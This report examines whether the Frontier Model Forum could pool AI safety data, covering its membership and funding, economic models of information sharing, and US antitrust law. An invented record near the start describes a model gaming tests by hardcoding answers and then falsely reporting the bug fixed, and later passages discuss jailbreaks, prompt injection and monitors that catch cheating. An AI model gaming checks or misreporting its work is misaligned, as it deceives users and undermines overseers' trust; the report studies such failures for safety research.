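# Can Industry Consortia Such as the Frontier Model Forum Produce Shared AI Safety Data?

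## What the Frontier Model Forum is and what would count as pooled safety data

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit industry body for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They fund its work on safety practices, safety research and the exchange of information about risks.

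While training and testing its models, each of these companies also accumulates records of them going wrong, most of which stay inside the company. The Forum looks like the natural place to pool these records, since the rivals already belong to it and sharing information is one of its stated purposes. Whether it can do so depends partly on what antitrust law lets competitors exchange, and partly on whether members share only what the most reluctant of them will accept, a pattern known as lowest-common-denominator disclosure. Even a successful exchange between six companies might be of no use to a university laboratory.

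### What an alignment dataset contains

An alignment dataset is a reusable collection of examples for training a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, or for testing or studying whether it does. Typical examples include transcripts of deception and of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The record below is invented, but a developer could plausibly keep one like it from a coding exercise.

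| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Repair a function that misreads dates, so that all twelve tests pass. Do not edit the tests. |
| Model transcript | Two attempted repairs, both of which fail. Then a new piece of code that returns the expected answer for each of the twelve test dates and does nothing for any other date. Then a closing message that the bug is fixed. |
| Label | Reward hacking, with a false report to the user. Two reviewers agreed. |
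| Model version | An internal checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), with its settings and the tools it had. |

The label separates this from a raw log. With a few thousand labelled records, an engineer can train a monitor that flags cheating, or measure how much cheating an existing monitor misses. The model version lets a researcher investigate at what stage of training the behaviour began. A good dataset also needs runs in which the model repaired the function honestly, and a count of how many runs the reviewers looked at. Without these, nobody can work out a false-alarm rate or say how common the behaviour is.

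Misuse data can have almost the same format. A record of a jailbreak, which is a technique for getting a model past its safeguards, also has a prompt, a response, a label and a model version. The difference is where the harmful aim comes from. In misuse data a person wants something dangerous and the model helps, whereas nobody asked the model in the table to cheat. The line is less clear when an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Its developer never intended that, but an attacker supplied the aim, so it makes more sense to file such cases under misuse. The distinction matters in practice because a filter that catches questions about pathogens is unlikely to help much against a model that fakes its test results.

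Threat intelligence is even further from pooled safety data. It covers who attackers are, what methods they use, and which accounts or internet addresses identify them. A security team can use it to block attackers quickly, but it contains little about how a model behaves when no attacker is present.

Industry bodies mostly publish written best practices. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, for example, describes a method for rating cyber jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how wide a range of capabilities they unlock, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to discover. Two companies that apply the framework can compare their findings, but the framework is not itself a dataset. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreaks similar ratings. That would require a common set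 of rated jailbreaks, which would be a dataset, though still one about misuse.

### Why developers might gain from pooling

Pooled data means data that two or more developers contribute to a common store that each can use. One argument for pooling is that it makes rare behaviours easier to find. Suppose that some form of deception turns up once in every 10,000 agent runs, and that reviewers at one company read 20,000 runs. They would find two examples on average, with about a 14% chance of finding none. If six companies each review that many runs and pool the results, they would find twelve on average, and the chance of finding none is negligible. Twelve examples are too few to train a monitor on, but they are enough to show developers that the behaviour occurs and is worth looking for.

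That arithmetic assumes that the behaviour is equally common in every company's models, which is doubtful. Some evidence of how much models differ comes from misuse testing. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI reports running the same attacks under the same conditions against four frontier models. Its testers found no reliable jailbreaks in the two strongest models but hundreds in the two weakest, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. If reward hacking and deception vary as much as safeguards do, pooling would yield few extra examples of any one failure.

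Pooling would instead add variety, which is also useful. A company that has trained a monitor on its own model's transcripts cannot tell whether the monitor has learned to recognise deception or only that model's verbal habits. Transcripts from a rival's model would help it find out. So there is a case for pooling either way, but the size of the gain depends on how failure rates compare across companies, and developers mostly keep those rates private.

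University researchers can usually query a released model, and can do almost anything with a model whose parameters are public, so they can provoke some kinds of misbehaviour themselves. But they cannot rerun the checkpoint in the table, because it never left the company, and they have no access to the training environment that rewarded the cheating or to the logs that record how often it happened. If the developer fixed the behaviour before release, its own records may be the only evidence of it. Outside researchers cannot replace the developers' data on this class of failure, so it matters a great deal whether the developers share it.

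### The Forum's history, members and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. In their founding announcement, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), they promised to benefit the whole AI ecosystem by advancing technical evaluations and benchmarks and by developing a "public library of solutions". Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 after showing, as every member must, that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of building in safety measures. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a congressional subcommittee on 4 June, the Forum's executive director named the same six firms as members. The launch page of the jailbreak framework carries statements from every member except Meta, but that is weak evidence that Meta has left.

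The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to facilitate information sharing among government, academia, civil society and industry. The Forum focuses mainly on large risks to public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. The mission statement does not mention misaligned models, though the mandates do not exclude them.

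The Frontier Model Forum has so far published mostly prose. By September 2026 its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports, public comments and news items, but no dataset. At least one of the briefs, from January 2026, is directly about alignment. It covers chain-of-thought monitorability, which is roughly how far an overseer can catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

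The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the conditions for joining. A company must prove that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks of such models, publish guidelines for evaluating and mitigating them, and have review processes that can delay or suspend a release. It must support safety research, including third-party evaluations. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help to fund them for at least three years. None of these conditions requires a member to contribute data. The scale requirement also excludes academic groups, however good their safety work is.

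For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company can therefore trail the leaders and still qualify.

The Forum is legally a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce, rather than a 501(c)(3) charity. Organisations of this type exist to advance their members' common interests, and many of them lobby, although the Forum has a policy against it. An operating board of member representatives oversees the executive director. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, four of whom, judging by their titles, work in policy or public affairs: Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, and OpenAI's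 head of national security policy. The other two are Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director from Amazon's cloud business. The board members seem well placed to negotiate an agreement between rivals, but they probably don't hold the training logs, so a decision to pool those logs would need the consent of research and legal departments that are not represented on the board.

Outsiders have no seat either. In September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page included a plan for a global advisory board of leaders from across the AI ecosystem to inform the Forum's work. In September 2026, the page no longer mentioned such a board.

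The Forum is also small. Its operating revenue, which comes from member fees, was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or about half a million dollars per member in 2025. Programmes took between 55% and 61% of spending over the two years, and most of the rest went on administration. So even if the Forum spent all its revenue, it would have had less than $2 million a year for all its programme work, from biosecurity to cyber. That is enough to run working groups and write reports, but it would be hard to collect, clean, label and secure transcripts from six companies on that budget unless the members did most of the labour themselves.

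### An agreement that moves information and a fund that moves money

Two arrangements connected with the Forum could in principle lead to shared data, and it is easy to run them together.

All six member firms signed the information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It is voluntary and covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Meserole describes the channel as private, and he argued in his testimony that such channels should put signal ahead of volume so that important warnings do not get lost in technical detail. This is sensible for alerts, but researchers want nearly the opposite from a dataset, because estimating rates and training monitors both require many cases, including routine ones.

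The AI Safety Fund is a joint fund, meaning that several developers pool money to pay for outside research, whether or not they also share their own data. The Forum's four founders set it up in late 2023 as a $12 million initiative with philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund at first, and the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it would close. Grantees can build datasets and release them to people outside the member companies. But grants do not include the funders' internal transcripts, so grantees may well be studying the same released models as everyone else.

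A pooled alignment dataset that outsiders could use would need to combine the two. Members would contribute their own records, and researchers would be able to obtain something produced from them.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google, also members of the Forum, on a separate standards organisation, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the companies first wanted federal oversight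 but went ahead alone after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

The new authority, which was still only a plan at the end of September 2026, would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. On Stan's account, it would write rules for pre-release model tests, incident reports and the certification of independent auditors, but its enforcement powers are still unspecified. The plan doesn't list a data pool, though the authority could still help create one, since reporting incidents in a common format would make companies' records easier to compare. It would help more if it tested models itself, because it would then hold results for several developers' models under identical conditions. The three companies were still discussing whether it should do so, according to *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা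 সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a second-hand account in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo.

### Four tests for a shared alignment dataset

Announcements about "sharing" and "collaboration" cover a wide range of activity, so it helps to put the same four questions to each.

1. Does a dataset exist? There must be a set of records that somebody can load and analyse. A taxonomy, a rating method or an agreement to share in future does not count.
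2. Does it concern misalignment? The records must show models departing from what their developers intended, and not just people trying to extract harmful help.
3. Did more than one developer contribute? Contributing means supplying records or internal access. Paying a grantee who then tests several companies' public models is useful, but the companies have pooled money and not data.
4. Can non-members get it? The people who matter most here are academics and open-weight developers, who publish their models' parameters for anyone to download and run. Gated access, meaning release only to applicants whom the data holder has vetted, is a partial pass, and how partial depends on who gets through the gate.

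A project can meet some of these criteria without producing pooled safety data. Several companies contributed to the jailbreak framework and anyone can read it, but it contains no records. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the AI Safety Fund supported, is a dataset of 322 questions that academic researchers can obtain. However, an outside group wrote it, and it measures whether a model could help somebody do dangerous laboratory work.

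The first test could miss a private pool of misalignment transcripts that the six members had already built, because outsiders might have no way of knowing about it. A lack of public evidence is therefore much stronger evidence against a public dataset than against a secret one. A secret pool might make the members' own models safer, but it would still fail the fourth test, which is fair to apply because the founders promised a public library in 2023.

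## Economic theory: when rivals pool data and when they hold it back

A company that prepares its records for a pool pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. Some of the most relevant formal work on this problem dates from the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to tell each other about cyberattacks through industry bodies called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). The Forum's information-sharing arrangement resembles these centers fairly closely.

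### Free riding and the exclusion rule

Suppose that each of the Forum's six members can prepare one dataset of misbehaviour records. A member gives up 3 units of value to prepare its dataset, and the finished dataset gives 1 unit to every member, including the one that made it. If all six contribute, each receives 6 units and gives up 3, for a net gain of 3.

If the pool is open to all, a member can free ride, which means using what others contribute while contributing nothing. When the other five contribute, a member that withholds gets 5 instead of 3. Withholding is better however many others contribute, because a member's own dataset always costs it 3 and returns only 1. So all six withhold, and each gets nothing.

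One remedy is to close the pool to members that don't contribute. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that the type of collective action problem can depend on whether a good is excludable (its holders can restrict who uses it) and whether it is rivalrous (one person's use leaves less for others). A dataset on a secure server is excludable but not rivalrous, so the members can lock out a free rider without losing anything themselves. Under this rule, a member's payoff is 3 if it contributes and 0 if it withholds.

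| One member's choice | Payoff if the other five contribute | Payoff if nobody else does |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute to an open pool | 3 | −2 |
| Withhold from an open pool | 5 | 0 |
| Contribute to a closed pool | 3 | −2 |
| Withhold from a closed pool | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows that the exclusion rule is not enough on its own. A member that contributes alone gives up 3 and gets back 1. At least three of the other five must also contribute before it gets back more than it gives up, so an empty pool can stay empty even though every member would prefer a full one.

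Academics and most open-weight developers have no frontier training records to offer, so a strict version of the rule would exclude them along with the free riders. The members could make an exception for academics, but if the academics then published the data, any company could use it without contributing.

### How far members must trust each other

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a general condition for when cooperation is rational. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They were writing about whether companies in a race would keep investing in safety, which is a different question from whether they would share data, but the condition carries over. A company should cooperate if

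p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where p is the probability it assigns to the others cooperating. The payoffs are a if everyone cooperates, b if the company cooperates alone, c if it defects while the others cooperate, and d if nobody cooperates.

For simplicity, assume that the other five members in the table either all contribute or all withhold. In the closed pool, the condition becomes 3p − 2(1 − p) > 0, so a member should contribute if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the others will. In the open pool, the left side is 5p − 2 and the right side is 5p, so the condition fails however likely the member thinks the others are to contribute.

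Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that help cooperation: high trust, a large gain from mutual cooperation, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting others, and a large loss if everyone defects. The exclusion rule changes only the gain from exploiting others, which it cuts from 5 to 0. Members could reduce the loss from cooperating alone by exchanging small batches of data in turn. Repetition also helps, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later, and Askell and colleagues think one-off games make the problem look harder than it is. But they expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, because a small advantage is then worth more.

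They also concede that real companies may be unable to tell whether a partner is keeping its side of an agreement. This is a serious problem for a data pool, because a member could satisfy the exclusion rule by contributing a few hundred dull records and keeping the interesting ones, and its partners could not see what it had left out. The rule therefore needs a minimum standard for contributions and someone to check that members meet it.

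### Withholding data that costs nothing to share

Firms can free ride even when sharing information costs them nothing. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. Both a firm's own spending and the part of its partner's spending that the partner shares as information make a breach less likely, with diminishing returns. Each firm tries to minimise the sum of its own spending and its expected losses from breaches. They deliberately assume that a breach at one firm has no effect on the other's profits, which removes commercial rivalry from the problem.

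If an outside body can enforce sharing at no cost, both firms gain. In one example, the firms would spend 10 and 8 without sharing. If the first shares a quarter of its work and the second shares half, they can get the same protection by spending about 7 and 6. Together they still spend too little, because neither counts the benefit to its partner. Their combined costs would be lowest if they spent about 6.4 and 8.5.

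Sharing can break down when each firm can choose how much to share. Suppose that the first firm in the example stops sharing. Its partner no longer receives any information, so it goes back to spending 8. The partner still shares half of that work, so the first firm can cut its own spending to 6. When the first firm was sharing, it hurt itself by letting its partner do less work and therefore pass less on. The partner now gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to keep sharing either. Gordon and colleagues conclude that, without further incentives, both firms share nothing.

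Whether this applies to alignment data depends on whether a rival's records replace a company's own work or make it more valuable. Gordon and colleagues assume they replace it, which is plausible for security fixes. The same logic holds if one member's transcripts let another cut back its own search for reward hacking. But if a developer uses a rival's transcripts to check its own monitor, they might lead it to do more work, and the argument for withholding would become an argument for sharing. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

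In the same framework, sharing can make a firm less secure. In another of the paper's examples, a firm that receives outside help cuts its own spending so far that its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it has saved money. The public might view that trade-off differently if the breach were an AI system harming third parties.

Gordon and colleagues propose that the sharing body charge each firm for its partner's losses and pay it a fixed subsidy in return. Each firm would then care about its partner's security as much as its own, and at the best outcome the payments would cancel out. But to set the payments, the body must be able to verify losses and know how spending affects each firm's risk. The Forum seems unlikely to manage this for misaligned models, because even their developers struggle to estimate the risk.

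The paper's evidence that free riding happens in practice is a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. These results are consistent with the theory but support it only weakly, since companies can have many other reasons to keep quiet about a breach.

### The cost of letting rivals read

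Frontier developers compete, so a contributor may lose some amount, L, each time a rival reads its data. With five rivals reading, a member of the closed pool gets 3 − 5L, so contributing is worthwhile only if L is below 0.6. The loss also raises the trust a member needs. At L = 0.3, it must think there is at least a 57% chance that the others will contribute, and at L = 0.5, at least an 80% chance.

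L includes more than lost sales. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses value if participants fear a competitive disadvantage, a regulatory penalty or legal liability. L also includes the risks of antitrust action and leaks. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies even if their fears have little basis in law. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, claiming that CERT had passed the company's reports to third parties, including potential competitors.

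Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, show that more competition can lead firms to share more information. In their model, two firms with similar products choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. A firm that shares more faces a higher leakage cost, because customers may hear about its breaches and leave. The information it shares also makes customers more confident in the rival's product.

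A firm can gain by sharing data that helps a rival attract customers, because a rival with stronger demand charges higher prices, which lets the first firm raise its own. Some sharing is profitable, up to the point where leakage outweighs this gain. When the two products are closer substitutes, price competition is more intense and the firms gain more by softening it. Larger firms also share more, because they benefit on more sales. One firm's sharing encourages the other's, so a firm that publicly commits first can draw in a hesitant partner.

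This looks encouraging for the Forum, whose members are mostly very large and sell fairly similar models, but two conditions have to hold. First, sharing must increase customers' demand for the rival's product, since Gal-Or and Ghose find that neither firm shares anything if sharing reduces that demand. Second, the shared information must not lower the rival's cost per sale by much, because a rival with lower costs can undercut the contributor.

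Alignment data could easily fail the second condition. A developer that monitors every action its agents take pays for that monitoring on every job. Data that helped a rival build a cheaper monitor would lower the rival's cost of serving each customer, and Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms have less reason to share in that case. They also report, as a preliminary result, that when firms differ in their ability to use shared information, the more capable firm may have less incentive to share. So the developer with the best safety team, whose records might be the most useful, could be the hardest to recruit.

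Even when sharing is profitable, firms in this model share less than the amount that would maximise their joint profits, and that amount is itself less than would be best for society. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore want governments to encourage firms to coordinate on security but forbid them from coordinating on prices.

### Two ways to decide what goes into the pool

In the examples so far, each member decides for itself whether to share. A consortium might instead require every member to approve a joint release. Suppose that each of six members is willing to share a given type of record with probability 0.7, independently of the others. If all six must approve, the probability of a release is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If each member may contribute without the others' approval, the probability of getting the two or more contributors that a pool needs is 1 − 0.3⁶ − 6 × 0.7 × 0.3⁵, or about 99%.

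The gap between 12% and 99% is central to the theory of lowest-common-denominator disclosure, because the companies are equally cautious in both cases and only the rule differs. Under unanimity, a joint release can never be more likely than approval by the most reluctant member. If five members each approve 90% of the time and a sixth approves 20% of the time, the chance that all six approve is also about 12%. Unanimity is even harder to reach when several departments within each company must agree. If three departments in each company must sign off, and each does so 90% of the time, a joint release needs 18 approvals and passes about 15% of the time.

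Requiring unanimity also makes the data that members do share less useful. One member may object to naming the model version and another to releasing full transcripts. The dataset everyone accepts might then contain little more than prompts and labels, which are not much use for training a monitor.

These figures assume that members decide independently, which they probably don't. They face the same laws and read the same news, so a lawsuit that frightens one is likely to frighten the rest. If their caution were perfectly correlated, both rules would pass 70% of record types. If members reacted alike to half the types and independently to the other half, unanimity would pass about 41% and individual contribution about 85%. Correlation therefore narrows the gap between the two rules, mainly by raising the share that unanimity passes.

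Free riding also makes contributions less likely, because a member willing to share may still leave the work to others. If only one in ten willing members prepares its data, the chance that anyone contributes falls from 99.9% to about 35%, and the chance that at least two do falls to about 6%. Requiring unanimity can work better here. If a joint release needs all six members to contribute, a member that refuses ends the release and gets nothing, so it cannot free ride.

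A veto therefore discourages free riding but gives great weight to caution, while individual contribution gives caution less weight but encourages free riding. The best way to fill a pool is probably to let members contribute individually and give access only to those that do. A public release would need another incentive, such as outside money to cover the cost of preparing the data. It is unclear which rule the Forum's members follow. Felstead noted in 2025 that very few details of their sharing mechanism were public, and the Forum's 2026 brief doesn't describe a voting procedure.

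### Jailbreaks, transcripts and training mixtures

Jailbreaks are about the easiest case for sharing. Attackers can often adapt a jailbreak that works on one company's model to another's, so a warning is valuable to several members. The record mostly describes what an attacker typed, which reveals little about how the company trains its models. The company also has to document the attack to fix it. When a dataset already exists for internal reasons, sharing it adds no preparation cost, so contributing to the closed pool is worthwhile as long as L is below 1 rather than 0.6.

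However, a developer with unusually strong safeguards, like the two whose models resisted FAR.AI's testers, might prefer its rivals to remain vulnerable. It would also gain less from their reports.

Misalignment transcripts are harder to share than jailbreaks. A full transcript of reward hacking can reveal the training task, the tools the model had and how the company scored the model's work, all of which may help a rival train a more capable model. It can also embarrass the company, especially if the model lied to a user, and journalists are unlikely to mention that other companies have similar transcripts. Labelling thousands of transcripts is also expensive. So both the preparation cost and L are likely to be higher.

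The most sensitive records are probably safety-training mixtures, meaning the kinds and proportions of examples a developer uses to train its model to behave well. Sharing a jailbreak can help a rival without hurting the contributor much, because blocking an attack rarely wins a customer. But a good training mixture makes a rival's product better, so the more useful the mixture is to others, the more its owner loses by sharing it.

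A consortium that let each member weigh its own costs would therefore tend to collect misuse data first, and might never collect much else. Removing details from the transcripts would reduce L, but would also make them less useful.

### When one developer's failure harms the rest

A company's safety problems may also hurt its rivals, contrary to what the case for withholding assumes. If one company's model caused a disaster, regulators might restrict all AI companies and customers might lose confidence in AI systems generally. Askell and colleagues list a large shared loss among the factors that favour cooperation. Gal-Or and Ghose rely on a milder spillover, in which one firm's sharing reassures its rival's customers.

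In the worked example, suppose that reading a dataset makes each rival one percentage point less likely to have a serious public failure, and that such a failure would cost every other developer 30. Each reader saves the contributor an expected 0.3. This reduces a leakage loss of 0.8, which would have ruled out sharing, to a net 0.5, and contributing to the closed pool is worthwhile again. If the saving exceeded the leakage loss by more than 0.4 per reader, a member would contribute even to an open pool, because helping its rivals would alone justify the cost.

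This is a good argument, but its strength depends on whom the public blames. If a chatbot gives an embarrassing answer, a competitor will probably gain some of its customers. A catastrophe caused by an autonomous agent seems much more likely to damage the whole industry. Companies therefore have the strongest reason to share data on failures that could be catastrophic. But they also have the least experience with these failures, so two companies could read the same transcripts and disagree widely about the value of sharing them.

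### What the models cannot show about actual firms

None of the numbers in the six-member example comes from a real company. In the example, sharing collapses when L passes 0.6, but L might be 0.1 for one developer and 2 for another, and companies have little reason to publish the figure even if they know it. The two security papers also consider only two firms each, and both were written when the concern was stolen customer records and faulty firewalls.

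People within a company can also disagree about what to share. A safety researcher may want to publish a transcript that the legal department wants to delete, and which of them prevails depends more on internal politics than on the payoffs that economic models assign to the company. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but they say this is implausible because the people who run and staff companies also care about the effects of their products. Gordon and colleagues leave out informal exchanges between people who know each other, though a lot of safety knowledge may spread this way.

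Gal-Or and Ghose assume that firms share truthful information, but acknowledge that firms may not do so without extra incentives, as earlier research on trade associations had found. Both security papers call for empirical studies of information-sharing organizations. The review *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* describes the existing AI literature as poorly grounded in the wider social science of collective action.

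Observing what companies share would not easily show why they withhold the rest. A developer that shares jailbreaks and withholds misalignment transcripts is behaving as the theory predicts for a firm with a high L. But it could just as well have cautious lawyers or no staff free to clean the data, and each explanation would call for a different remedy.

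## Legal texts: what antitrust law lets AI developers share

Developers may keep their records to themselves partly because their lawyers are cautious. In a 2024 submission to the US government, which Felstead quotes, Anthropic wrote that clarity on antitrust would help determine whether and how AI companies can collaborate on safety standards. A pool of safety data could cause antitrust problems if its members used what they learned to compete less with each other, or if they used the pool to keep other companies out of the market.

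### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Most US law on agreements between competitors comes from Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few types of agreement as illegal per se, which means nobody has to prove harm and good intentions are no defence. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output usually fall into this group. Courts judge almost everything else under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

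Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides on its own to publish its reward-hacking transcripts faces little legal risk under it. Antitrust law might therefore explain why developers hesitate to share records with each other, but it does not explain well why they publish so few.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all enforce antitrust law. Customers and competitors can also sue, and a private plaintiff who wins normally collects three times its losses. Businesses and individuals bring most US antitrust suits, so a developer has to worry about private lawsuits as well as the current government's views.

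### When exchanging information breaks the law

In United States v. Container Corp. (1969), the Supreme Court considered 18 makers of cardboard boxes that accounted for about 90% of shipments from plants in the south-eastern United States. When one asked another what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, the other usually answered, and expected the same favour in return. The Court found a violation even though the companies had not agreed on any price. A few sellers dominated the market, their boxes were interchangeable and buyers chose on price, so knowing a rival's quote tended to stop prices from falling.

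The Court took a more lenient view of information exchange in United States v. United States Gypsum (1978). Plasterboard makers had been phoning each other to check the prices they were offering to particular customers. The Court explained that such exchanges are not illegal per se, because information can also make a market more competitive. The structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most, and exchanging current prices poses the greatest danger to competition.

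Sharing information carries more antitrust risk for the Forum's members because only a few companies build the most capable models, but the type of information mostly counts in their favour. A transcript of a model cheating on a coding test, for example, contains no prices. Developers already publish many of their prices, so a rival would most like to know when the next model will come out and how good it will be. Sharing a safety record creates antitrust risk to the extent that it reveals this.

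Pooling can also do harm without affecting prices if it removes the incentive to be first with an improvement. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main US carmakers, which had agreed in the 1950s to share patents on pollution-control equipment. The department alleged that they had also agreed to hold the equipment back, so that none would have to install it before the others. The carmakers settled without admitting this. AI developers would run the same risk if they pooled their monitoring research and agreed that nobody would deploy an expensive monitor until everyone did.

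Public safety is not a general defence. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was unsafe. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of comments from antitrust experts, thinks this case arguably stops courts from weighing safety benefits against competitive harm at all. Members of a data pool could still defend it on ordinary competitive grounds, because better monitors make products more reliable, which customers want.

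An agreement about what to do with the data would be much harder to defend. Felstead analyses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which every developer pauses work on similar models when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. This raises little antitrust concern if each developer decides for itself whether to pause. If they sign a contract to pause together, a court might well treat it as a restriction of output and condemn it per se. They would have a better argument for the rule of reason if a common outside auditor applied objective tests, and a pause required by law would not be a violation. So a data pool is safest if its members make no promises about what they will do after reading the data.

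### When a pool shuts out rivals

The Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that supplied each other with news. Its by-laws barred members from selling news to non-members and made it much harder for a competitor of an existing member to join. In Associated Press v. United States (1945), the Supreme Court upheld an order against these by-laws, even though other news agencies existed and a newspaper could survive without the AP. The cooperative could still choose its members, but it could not consider how a new member would affect competition with existing ones.

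The Associated Press case makes it harder to defend the exclusion rule, which closes a pool to companies that don't contribute. The two rules differ, though, because the Associated Press gave its members a way to keep out competitors who were willing to pay and contribute. A rule that anyone may join by contributing records of a fixed standard would be much easier to defend. The Supreme Court also held in Northwest Wholesale Stationers (1985) that expelling a member from a cooperative is not illegal per se unless the cooperative has market power or controls something rivals need to compete.

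If the Forum limited a valuable data pool to members who meet its scale requirement, a smaller developer with good records of its own could reasonably complain, and more strongly as the pool became more useful. *The "Safety" Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, makes the broader argument that companies that help set a safety threshold gain some influence over whether a competitor's model can pass it. That danger is plausible, though the article is an opinion piece and concedes that the law here is untested.

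Opening the pool to everyone would remove this risk but bring back free riding. A reasonable compromise would be to let outsiders pay a fee or do some of the labelling instead of contributing transcripts.

### Shelters that already exist

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is the closest fit for a data pool. Congress passed it in 1984 for joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. It requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. Its definition of a joint venture includes experiments, testing and "the collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information", which fairly describes what a pool would do. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing the agreement, a private plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not three times that amount.

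The Act does not protect an exchange of information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution, unless the venture reasonably requires it. It also excludes agreements to divide a market or to restrict how a member sells its products. Felstead points out that the guarantee applies to companies "making or performing a contract", which might leave out informal exchanges between researchers. The Forum's 2025 agreement is signed, but it is voluntary and never obliges a company to share anything, so it is not obvious that a company sharing information under it is performing a contract.

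A stricter contract could fall under another exclusion. The Act does not cover agreements that require members to share "developments" from outside the venture, except where this is needed to protect proprietary information. Reward-hacking logs come from each member's own training runs, so a rule that every member must hand over a minimum number could arguably fall outside the Act, although that would be an odd result for a law that expressly covers exchanging research information. The members could reduce the doubt by running some of the tests jointly, so that the venture itself produced the records.

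The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection to a narrower set of records. Private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes. The definition of an indicator includes methods of defeating a security control. Price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of information about future competitive plans remain illegal.

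This exemption may not last. Congress first set it to expire on 30 September 2025 and has since extended it to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate's version had stalled by early November. A short extension is enough for sharing an indicator, which a company can do in an afternoon, but it gives little legal certainty to a data pool that would take years to build.

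A developer can ask the Justice Department for a business review of a specific plan. The Department replies that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that frontier developers have not asked because a reply that declines to say would leave them worse off than before. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that an applicant must also disclose "all relevant data" and whatever else the Department requests, which is unappealing for a company worried about its unreleased models.

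The Department relaunched the programme on 8 July 2026 with an "open invitation" to companies. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had given Institutional Shareholder Services in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). The withdrawal confirms that such letters are not permanent, but a letter that lasted 39 years would last longer than most AI datasets, so this is little reason to avoid requesting one.

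### The missing guidelines

From 2000 until December 2024, companies could also consult collaboration guidelines issued jointly by the Justice Department and the FTC. These included "safety zones" in which the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful. One covered collaborators with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could closely substitute for it. Felstead doubts that either would have helped frontier developers, because there are so few of them.

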